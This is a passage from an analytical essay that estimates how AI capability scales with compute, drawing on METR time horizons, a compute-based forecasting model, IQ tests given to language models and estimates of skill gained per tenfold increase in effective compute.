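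This reply works for predictions of benchmark scores near the level of the models in the fit. It does not support Epoch AI's stronger claim that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Public reaction doesn't support that claim either, since many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the second is nearly twice as large on the index. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases in between made the later step feel smaller, or that the scores for the older models are wrong. The same mismatch would also appear if a point on the index represented a larger improvement at some levels than at others.

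Lewis's objection applies to the estimate of nine doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the estimate extends a slope measured on models scoring 96 to 129 to the range from 126 to 150. If a point represents more capability in the upper range than in the lower one, nine doublings are too few, and if it represents less, they are too many. A developer could avoid the problem by scaling up GPT-4's training recipe until the resulting model matched GPT-5, then counting the doublings of compute. That count would be the same on any scale that ranks the models correctly. Nobody has run this experiment, which would take around 10^28 FLOP, more than anyone can yet afford.

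## Length of tasks: METR's time horizon and computing power

Working time is easier to understand than points on an unfamiliar capability index, so METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

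### Timing people, then testing models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. The professionals have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knew the project would be faster. METR then gives each model tools and six attempts at every task, and fits the same logistic curve as the capability index, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty.

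A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded figures:

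| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left too few failures to show where its ability ends. Even if its horizon were only 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be just under five months.

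In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

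Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look misleadingly fast as models crossed the easier range, but in the table the horizon grew more slowly from 4 to 40 minutes than it did afterwards.

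### A model of horizon and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how the trend would change if computing power grew more slowly. Their model begins with

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the horizon, C training compute, A the software multiplier and F any smooth function. The horizon thus depends only on effective compute. A second equation describes how research improves the software:

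dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power a developer uses for trial runs. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experimenting speeds up research, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Write g for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm. Differentiating the first equation gives

g_Y = γ·(g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and software stays the same.

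The second equation determines g_A. Dividing it by A shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, software progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The rate settles where the two grow equally fast, which means β·g_A = λ·g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the gap from this steady rate halves within months, because computing power is growing so fast.

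Now suppose that developers split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate g as the total, and

g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, as long as γ stays constant. To argue that it does, Whitfill and colleagues point to the period from 2019 to 2025, when horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. If λ/β did not change, γ cannot have changed either, even though compute rose by many orders of magnitude. Only a power law has a constant γ, so

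ln Y = a + γ·ln(A·C)

This is the general formula for logarithmic returns, with the logarithm of the horizon as the score.

The historical data cannot establish the causal part of this argument. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. The compute series is also approximate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, then guessed which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them.

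### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute among AI models that share a recipe, with the same slope across recipes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

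The analysis fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. After allowing for those levels, the shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trends began to level off at the largest sizes.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the bigger ones had less text for their size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss and the least compute that could have reached it. The small models had far more text than was optimal, so this adjustment reduced their compute the most, which straightened the lines and raised R² to 0.949.

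A curve that allows γ to decline as compute grows fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Its one extra parameter accounts for almost half of the variation the straight lines leave unexplained. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and several of the 30 points describe the same model on different benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory, but not decisive.

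All these models also have short horizons. Llama 3.1-405B scores close to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the capability index, which suggests a horizon of less than ten minutes. Given Fithian's results, a slope estimated in that range may not hold for tasks of several hours.

### Minutes per doubling

Whitfill and colleagues' fitted slope is γ ≈ 0.454. One doubling of training compute at fixed software therefore multiplies the horizon by

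2^0.454 ≈ 1.37

a gain of 37%. A model with a one-hour horizon would reach about 1 hour 22 minutes. A tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times, and doubling the horizon takes 2.2 doublings of compute.

The capability index provides another route to the same quantity. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores, C_m, to METR's horizons and obtained

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C_m − 4.58)

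They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models with known horizons and used the rest to check it. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to the values in the table above.

Doubling compute adds k·ln 2 to the capability score, where k is the slope estimated within model families. This multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69·k·ln 2), which equals 2^(3.69·k).

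| Source of the slope | Exponent (γ or 3.69·k) | Longer horizon per doubling | Horizon multiplied per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 37% | 2.8 |
| Index, Llama 3.1 | 0.443 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Index, Qwen 2.5 | 0.554 | 47% | 3.6 |
| Index, average of three Llama generations | 0.620 | 54% | 4.2 |
| Index, Llama 2 | 0.738 | 67% | 5.5 |

Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168 gives 54%, compared with 37%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of models. For Llama 3.1, which both groups studied, the two methods almost agree, although this is partly luck because Ho and colleagues did not adjust compute for the amount of training text. The methods are also not fully independent, since both rely on benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. If each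 doubling of compute adds 2 to 3 ECI points, it lengthens that horizon by 32% to 52%.

Growth in training compute alone would not produce the observed trend at any of these rates. At 2.3 doublings of compute a year, a slope of 0.454 yields about one doubling of the time horizon a year, but a seven-month doubling time means 1.7 doublings a year and a four-month one means three. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the rest of the growth in the horizon comes from software progress.

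Their model also implies a second, larger value for a doubling. If a developer doubles its experimental compute as well, the extra experiments eventually produce better software, and the exponent becomes γ·(1 + λ/β). OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so this exponent is close to 1, which would mean that doubling all research compute eventually roughly doubles the horizon. The 37% figure is the right one for a forecaster who already counts software progress separately, because the larger figure would count the software gains from experiments twice.

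### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the horizon's growth rate by multiplying its past growth rate by the ratio of future to past compute growth, so they do not need the value of γ. To estimate future compute growth, they use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assume that spending continues to grow at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They also assume that computing power per dollar improves at its 2018–2025 rate throughout.

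Under these assumptions, compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If γ also declines with compute, as the better-fitting curve implies, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

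Results from 2026 can help check the projected dates, but not the slowdown itself, which is still ahead. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and a month is 170 working hours, models would reach a one-month horizon in about May 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, or about May 2027 with a four-month doubling time. Starting from 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the seven-month pace gives early 2029, the same year as the paper's simple trend. So unless the true horizon was near the bottom of the interval, models are on course to reach one-month tasks before most of the projected slowdown, and 2033 looks too late for METR's kind of task.

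A temporary boost may explain some of the faster pace. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on its own attempts at tasks and reward the successful ones. This training started with a tiny share of compute, so its share could grow quickly, but only for a few years.

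Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index without any slowdown and forecast a 17-week horizon for October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Small differences in capability become large ones when converted to time horizons. At their forecast score of 4.4, their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks, so the 17-week figure is only a rough guide. For Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 ECI points, the formula gives about 21 hours, already above the 16-hour limit of the tasks behind the formula.

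AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The METR horizons estimated from index scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes outsiders, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. The rest probably arises because METR chose tasks that are self-contained and easy to score automatically.

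Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Growth was faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks, they went from 13% to 35%. They did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The growth rate of the 50% horizon may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks that an agent has to get right most of the time.

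### Research labour as a bottleneck

The 37% gain is calculated with software held fixed, so it does not depend on what drives software progress, but the forecast does. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experiments limit software progress, and that extra researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

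In an appendix they relax the assumption by replacing E with E^(1−s)·L^s, where L is research labour and s its share. The growth of the horizon becomes

g_Y = γ·[g_C + (λ/β)·((1 − s)·g_E + s·g_L)]

For OpenAI, they use s = 0.67, λ/β = 0.95 and a staff that grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. With these values, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

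The difference is small only because the staff grows slowly. If AI agents made effective research labour grow fivefold a year, as fast as frontier training compute, halving the growth of compute would reduce horizon growth by only about a third.

Labour could also grow because the software improves. Suppose labour rises by 1% for every 1% rise in A. With the same values, that extra labour raises A by a further 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64%, which increases labour again. Each round of growth is smaller than the last, so progress speeds up but still depends on compute. Software progress would sustain itself only if labour rose by more than about 1.6% for each 1% rise in A. These values come from a company staffed by people, and nobody knows whether they hold when agents do much of the research.

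A survey at OpenAI gives a rough independent estimate of labour's share, s. Researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these losses would reduce research output equally, 0.7^(1−s) = 0.6^s, so s is about 0.41. This gives compute more weight than Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.67 does, but it is still far from the labour share of zero in their main model. Opinions about a three-month loss may be a poor guide to long-run research.

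The most direct evidence against the compute-only assumption comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined internal data on the company's research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80%.

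Faster growth in experimental compute could in principle reconcile these findings with the compute-only model, but the increase would have to be enormous. Suppose λ/β is 0.95 and training and experimental compute had both been growing fivefold a year. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast while training compute kept growing fivefold, experimental compute would have to grow about a hundredfold a year. Even at the low end of METR's interval, it would have to grow about 26-fold a year.

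METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Naam notes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which can be easier than leading. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that assessment.

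Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because agents need computing power too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Whitfill and colleagues count only training and experiments as research compute. If agents now do a growing share of the research, some inference compute should also count, and slower growth in computing power would limit the number of agents doing research as well as the size of training runs.

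## IQ tests given to language models: IQ points per doubling

An IQ score shows how a person did on a test compared with other people. Test-makers try their questions on a large sample, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and use a bell curve to convert each result into a score. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 40 above 130 and one in 750 above 145, according to *What AI Scores While We Can Still Keep Score*. Most people have some idea what an IQ of 130 means, so a rate in IQ points per doubling of computing power would be easier to picture than one in index points.

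### The TrackingAI tests

Most press reports about the IQs of AI models rely on Maxim Lott's *Tracking AI*, a website that publishes models' answers to daily quizzes. Its public test is the *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs. Each of the test's 35 puzzles shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks one of six shapes to complete the pattern. People have 25 minutes, every puzzle counts equally, and wrong answers don't lower the score. Scores can only range from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test does not replace a professional one.

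In his March 2024 post *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott explained that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the picture. He therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Guessing would get about six right. Claude 3, released that month, was the first model to score above 100 IQ points.

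According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, o1 later got 25 right and scored higher than about nine in ten people, which corresponds to an IQ of roughly 120. The twelve additional correct answers added about 35 IQ points, or about three points each. The puzzles were public, so they might have been in o1's training data. To check, Lott made a new set and kept it off the internet, and o1 still had a large lead over other models on it.

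TrackingAI now gives text models the descriptions and vision models the original pictures. If a model refuses to answer, the site can ask it up to ten times and scores the latest answer, according to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). Each published score averages the seven latest attempts and has no margin of error, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The table combines the scores in these reports with later ones from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) and Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026).

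| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | 122 | 107 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 130 |

Small differences in the table mean little. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 35 puzzles, the standard deviation of its score from one attempt to the next is up to 2.7 correct answers, or about eight IQ points. Averaging seven attempts reduces this to about three points, if the errors are independent.

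The public test also cannot measure further gains, since its highest score is 145. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* nevertheless reported a score of 150 in April 2026, so TrackingAI evidently uses its own rule to convert correct answers into IQ points above Mensa Norway's range. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that a separate site, AI IQ, scored GPT-5.5, the leading model of May 2026, at about 136.

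### The trend per doubling

The offline test gives the better trend because it has no published answers and its best score has not yet reached a known ceiling. In *AI Models Hit 98th Percentile*, Diakov reports that the leading model beat 98% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 131, two years after the best score was 92. That is a gain of 19 points a year. Other start and end dates give 15 to 20 points a year.

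The student paper *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found a much steeper rise, from about 70 in May 2024 to about 125 in September 2025, or 41 points a year. The difference is partly due to the low starting score. Jaš projected scores of 140 in June 2026 and 145 in September 2026, but the best offline score in spring 2026 was 130, only 14 points above o3's score a year earlier. For the public test, Jaš projected scores as high as 170, a score that test cannot give.

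To convert a yearly gain into a gain per doubling, divide it by the number of times effective compute doubles in a year. Effective compute includes software progress as well as training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress adds a factor of two or three, effective compute grows about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. A gain of 15 to 20 points a year is then 4.5 to 6 points per doubling. If software improves 20-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute would grow a hundredfold, and each doubling would add only 2.3 to 3 points.

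Comparing two models from the same generation gives an estimate of IQ points per doubling that doesn't depend on time. On TrackingAI's offline test, Claude Opus 5 scored 130 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113. Opus costs about 2.5 times as much per token. If price is proportional to size and Anthropic trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, Opus used about six times as much training compute, and the 17-point gap is 6.4 points per doubling. If both models were trained on the same text, Opus used only 2.5 times as much compute, and the gap is 13 points per doubling. However, price is a poor guide to size, and distillation could have raised Sonnet's score.

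### An estimate from the width of two curves

A much higher figure, 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, comes from an argument that uses no IQ scores for models. It starts from the idea of logarithmic returns, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman stated in February 2025. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, by the blogger just a tourist, paraphrases him as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

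Item response theory describes both people and models by logistic curves. Between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The distance between those two points, the width of the curve, is therefore

w = ln 81/α ≈ 4.39/α

where α is the slope. The argument then uses three rough figures:

- A typical AI benchmark goes from 10% to 90% solved in six to 24 months, or about a year.
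- Effective compute grows about tenfold in that time.
- Among people, the chance of solving a typical IQ question goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, with most questions between 25 and 70.

If the two widths measure the same change in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 50 IQ points, and a doubling is worth 15. With an error of up to a factor of two either way, the range is 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase, or 7.5 to 30 per doubling.

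The assumption that the widths are comparable is the weak point. They would be comparable if the same questions had produced both curves, but benchmarks differ greatly in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. On the capability index, a benchmark with a slope of 3 has a curve one-third as wide as one with a slope of 1. The same models, with the same compute, would then appear to gain three times as many IQ points per doubling on the steeper benchmark.

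We can also directly check the claim that a tenfold increase in effective compute takes a benchmark score from 10% to 90%. With software fixed, effective compute rises exactly as fast as training compute, so the claim should hold within a family of models. The table applies it to the pairs of Llama models that Epoch AI tested, allowing for guessing on GPQA Diamond. The last two columns work backwards from the actual scores, keeping the 50-point width for people.

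| Pair and benchmark | Doublings | Start | Predicted | Actual | Width in tenfolds | IQ points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B, MATH Level 5 | 3.5 | 8% | 90% | 22% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B, GPQA Diamond | 3.5 | 30% | 91% | 38% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B, MATH Level 5 | 2.3 | 39% | 93% | 45% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B, GPQA Diamond | 2.3 | 45% | 91% | 51% | 8 | 1.9 |

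The predictions miss by 40 points or more. Noise in the scores cannot account for that.

Even the one-year figure looks too short for some benchmarks. Corrected for guessing, the GPQA Diamond scores of Claude 2 and Grok 4, released two years apart, imply that the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.6 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gives 20 IQ points per tenfold increase, or 6 per doubling, which is close to the TrackingAI trend.

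Correcting for the mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark favours the higher estimate. The mix makes the benchmark's curve wider than the curve of any one question, whereas the 50-point width for people comes from single questions. If the difficulties vary about as much as a single curve spreads, the benchmark's curve is 1.4 times as wide as a single question's. However, to raise the Llama results to 15 points per doubling, single questions would need curves four to twelve times as steep as the whole benchmark's. That is possible if the benchmark's questions vary greatly in difficulty, but nobody has shown it.

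The estimate of 50 points per tenfold increase also implies a gain of 50 points a year, while TrackingAI's offline scores rose by 15 to 20. Models' uneven abilities may explain the difference. People who solve the hard puzzles usually solve the easy ones too, but a model may solve some hard puzzles while failing easy ones. Its total score then starts rising earlier and reaches the top later than its chance of solving any particular puzzle. If so, the TrackingAI trend is a lower bound.

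The trend of 4.5 to 6 IQ points per doubling does not isolate the effect of training compute at fixed software. Practice on similar puzzles and longer reasoning before each answer have also raised scores, which pushes the estimate up. Uneven abilities push it down, and no one has measured the size of these effects. The trend still gives the better figure for these puzzles because it comes from models that took the test.

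### Curves shaped by design

A sceptic may argue, much as Lewis does about the capability index, that these curves reflect the choices of benchmark designers rather than the nature of intelligence. Designers choose questions hard enough to keep a benchmark useful for a while, so the curves might look much the same whether AI were improving quickly or slowly.

A defender of the logarithmic scale can reply that the limits of 0% and 100% force a curve to bend but do not make it symmetrical. The curves are roughly symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but against compute itself they would be lopsided, and later benchmarks would have far wider curves than earlier ones. The logarithm therefore gives the simpler description, and Ruan and colleagues' nearly straight lines within model families also support using it.

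The reply does not answer the objection as it applies to the conversion rate. Designers can make a benchmark last three years instead of one by adding easy and hard questions. The estimate would then fall from 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in computing power to about 17, although the models had not changed.

### Extending the scale to 1,000

If the rate of 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute held indefinitely, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. With compute split equally between model size and text, it would also take about a billion times as much training text.

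Physics limits how much of this increase can come from better hardware. Landauer's limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit, leaves room for perhaps five more tenfold improvements in ordinary processors. Better algorithms might supply another five, though that is a guess. The other eight would require more machines and more electricity, and data centres already use around 1% of the world's supply. Even computers powered by the Sun's whole output might have only about 10^25 times the computing power of today's AI chips. At 50 points per tenfold increase, that would add about 1,250 points, so an IQ of around 2,000 may be impossible anywhere in the solar system.

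Over shorter periods, the assumed rate matters more than the physics. A model at 130 in 2026 that gained 50 points a year would reach 330 in 2030 and 480 in 2033. At 15 to 20 points a year, it would reach 190 to 210 in 2030 and 235 to 270 in 2033. Moore's law alone, with one doubling every two years, would add 7.5 points a year at the higher rate and no more than 3 at the lower.

Such numbers no longer describe a rank among people, because on a bell curve an IQ of 195 already corresponds to about one person in eight billion. Item response theory could extend the scale, because a 50-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a typical question by 81 wherever the two test-takers are on the scale. A system 100 points ahead of a person who solves 5% of some set of problems would then solve 99.7% of them. As with Elo ratings, only differences have meaning, so IQ 200 is not twice IQ 100. But this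 extension assumes that the chance of solving a question rises with ability in a similar way for questions far beyond any human ability as for ordinary test questions, and nobody can check this by testing people.

At the higher rate of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the 90 points between people three standard deviations below average and people three above correspond to a 60-fold difference in effective compute. At the TrackingAI rate, they correspond to a factor of at least 30,000. Human brains do not differ anywhere near that much in size or energy use. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) treats the relation between machine scaling laws and differences among people as an open puzzle. People might differ instead in how efficiently their brains learn, or in how much of the brain they can apply to abstract problems. IQ points may also measure different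 things in people and in models.

### What a model's score means

The most obvious reason to doubt these scores is contamination. In April 2025, models scored 9 to 31 points higher on the public test than on the offline one. Jaš suggests that the public questions were in the models' training data, and notes that older models did relatively well on the public test. A harder offline test or a stricter conversion into IQ points could also produce a gap, but would not easily explain why the gap varies so much between models.

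Like practice on test-like tasks, contamination makes a rate per doubling too high only if newer models have had more of it.

The offline test reduces this risk but does not remove it, because models can practise on other puzzles of the same type, including those in ARC, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice accounted for much of the apparent progress on MMLU. Human test-takers can practise too, but most people in the samples used to set the norms have not worked through thousands of similar puzzles.

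How Lott presents a puzzle can matter more than which model answers it. Ekonomim lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 130 when the puzzles are described in words and 82 when they are shown as pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro does the reverse, scoring 73 with words and 145 with pictures. A fault in how that model received or formatted the text may explain the 73 better than poor reasoning does. Whatever the cause, the 72-point gap is nearly five standard deviations, and psychologists would not give a person a single IQ if two versions of a test differed by that much.

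Describing a visual puzzle in words also removes part of the task. Someone who writes that a shape has three sides and a striped filling has already picked out features that might matter, which human test-takers have to find themselves. *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (Cohen, 2024) describes research at the University of Southern California that gave models the visual puzzles directly, which is closer to what human test-takers face.

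The norms cause a deeper problem, because a score of 130 predicts other things about a person that it may not predict about a model. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. This is why a 25-minute puzzle test can help predict a person's vocabulary or performance at work. Models often break this pattern. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes how ChatGPT earned top marks on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge in 2023, yet failed a simple riddle. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam. According to Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, the exam checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when a tester repeats or slightly rewords them.

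A model's IQ score also depends on the field tested. *What AI Scores While We Can Still Keep Score* derives IQ equivalents for mathematics from the share of Americans who reach each level of school competitions. By that method, o1 scored 144 in 2024, about 24 points above its result on Lott's puzzles. The method probably overstates the equivalent IQ, since most people never enter these competitions, but o1's ability would still be uneven across fields even if the correct figure were much lower.

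There is evidence for a general factor among models too. Ruan and colleagues' first component and Ho and colleagues' capability score each capture most of the differences between models in a single number. But their samples include both small, old models and large, new ones, so training compute and better data could raise all of a model's scores together even if the underlying abilities were separate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen because both grow with age.

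Comparisons of models at a similar level show the differences more clearly. Burnham's "Claudiness" is an example. The general factor is less of a problem for a rate per doubling than for interpreting an individual score. If compute raises all abilities together, a rate measured on puzzles may roughly carry over to other tasks, whatever the reason for the correlation.

The meaning of an IQ score would not carry over from people to models if models solved the puzzles in ways that people don't. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* draws the comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. A model that exploits patterns in how puzzle-makers design wrong answers could score higher with every doubling of computing power while learning little about reasoning.

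Researchers can look for such shortcuts by checking whether the same questions are hard for people and models. *Nonhuman Intelligence* describes giving what were said to be 26 of Lott's questions to Claude 3 Opus fifty times. This can show which questions are hard for that model, but not how success changes with ability, because runs of a single model differ mainly by chance. To measure that change, researchers would need to give unpublished questions to a large sample of people and to a family of models with known training compute. They could then compare the order of difficulty and measure the width of each question's curve in both IQ points and doublings of compute. The two widths would give a conversion rate without taking one of them from a different test.

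## Human exams and brain size: standard deviations per tenfold

An IQ score compares a test-taker with people in general. To judge whether an AI system could do a particular job, it is more useful to compare it with people who already do that job. Greenblatt (2025) estimated how far extra effective compute moves a system up within that narrower group. The essay, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, appeared in June on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It concerns a future in which AI systems already do nearly all the research at an AI company.

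In that setting, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in effective compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of skill within a profession. The developer could also run 3 times as many copies of the system, each working 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt warns that 1.2 is falsely precise and means a bit more than 1, with very wide margins.

Multiplying by 0.301 gives a skill gain of 0.36 SD per doubling, along with 39% more copies and 7% more speed. If one SD is 15 IQ points, the skill gain is about 5 IQ points.

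That conversion is loose, mainly because members of a profession resemble one another more than people in general do. If their IQs had an SD of 10 points, the same gain would be 3.6 points. Skill at a job is also not the same thing as IQ. In addition, the estimate is about better software, which can reduce the compute needed to run a model. Ten times more physical training compute, divided equally between model size and training text, produces a model about three times as large, so a developer could run fewer copies on the same chips. Greenblatt is guessing that software progress might allow the combination of skill, copies and speed, and the evidence below bears only on skill.

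### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams

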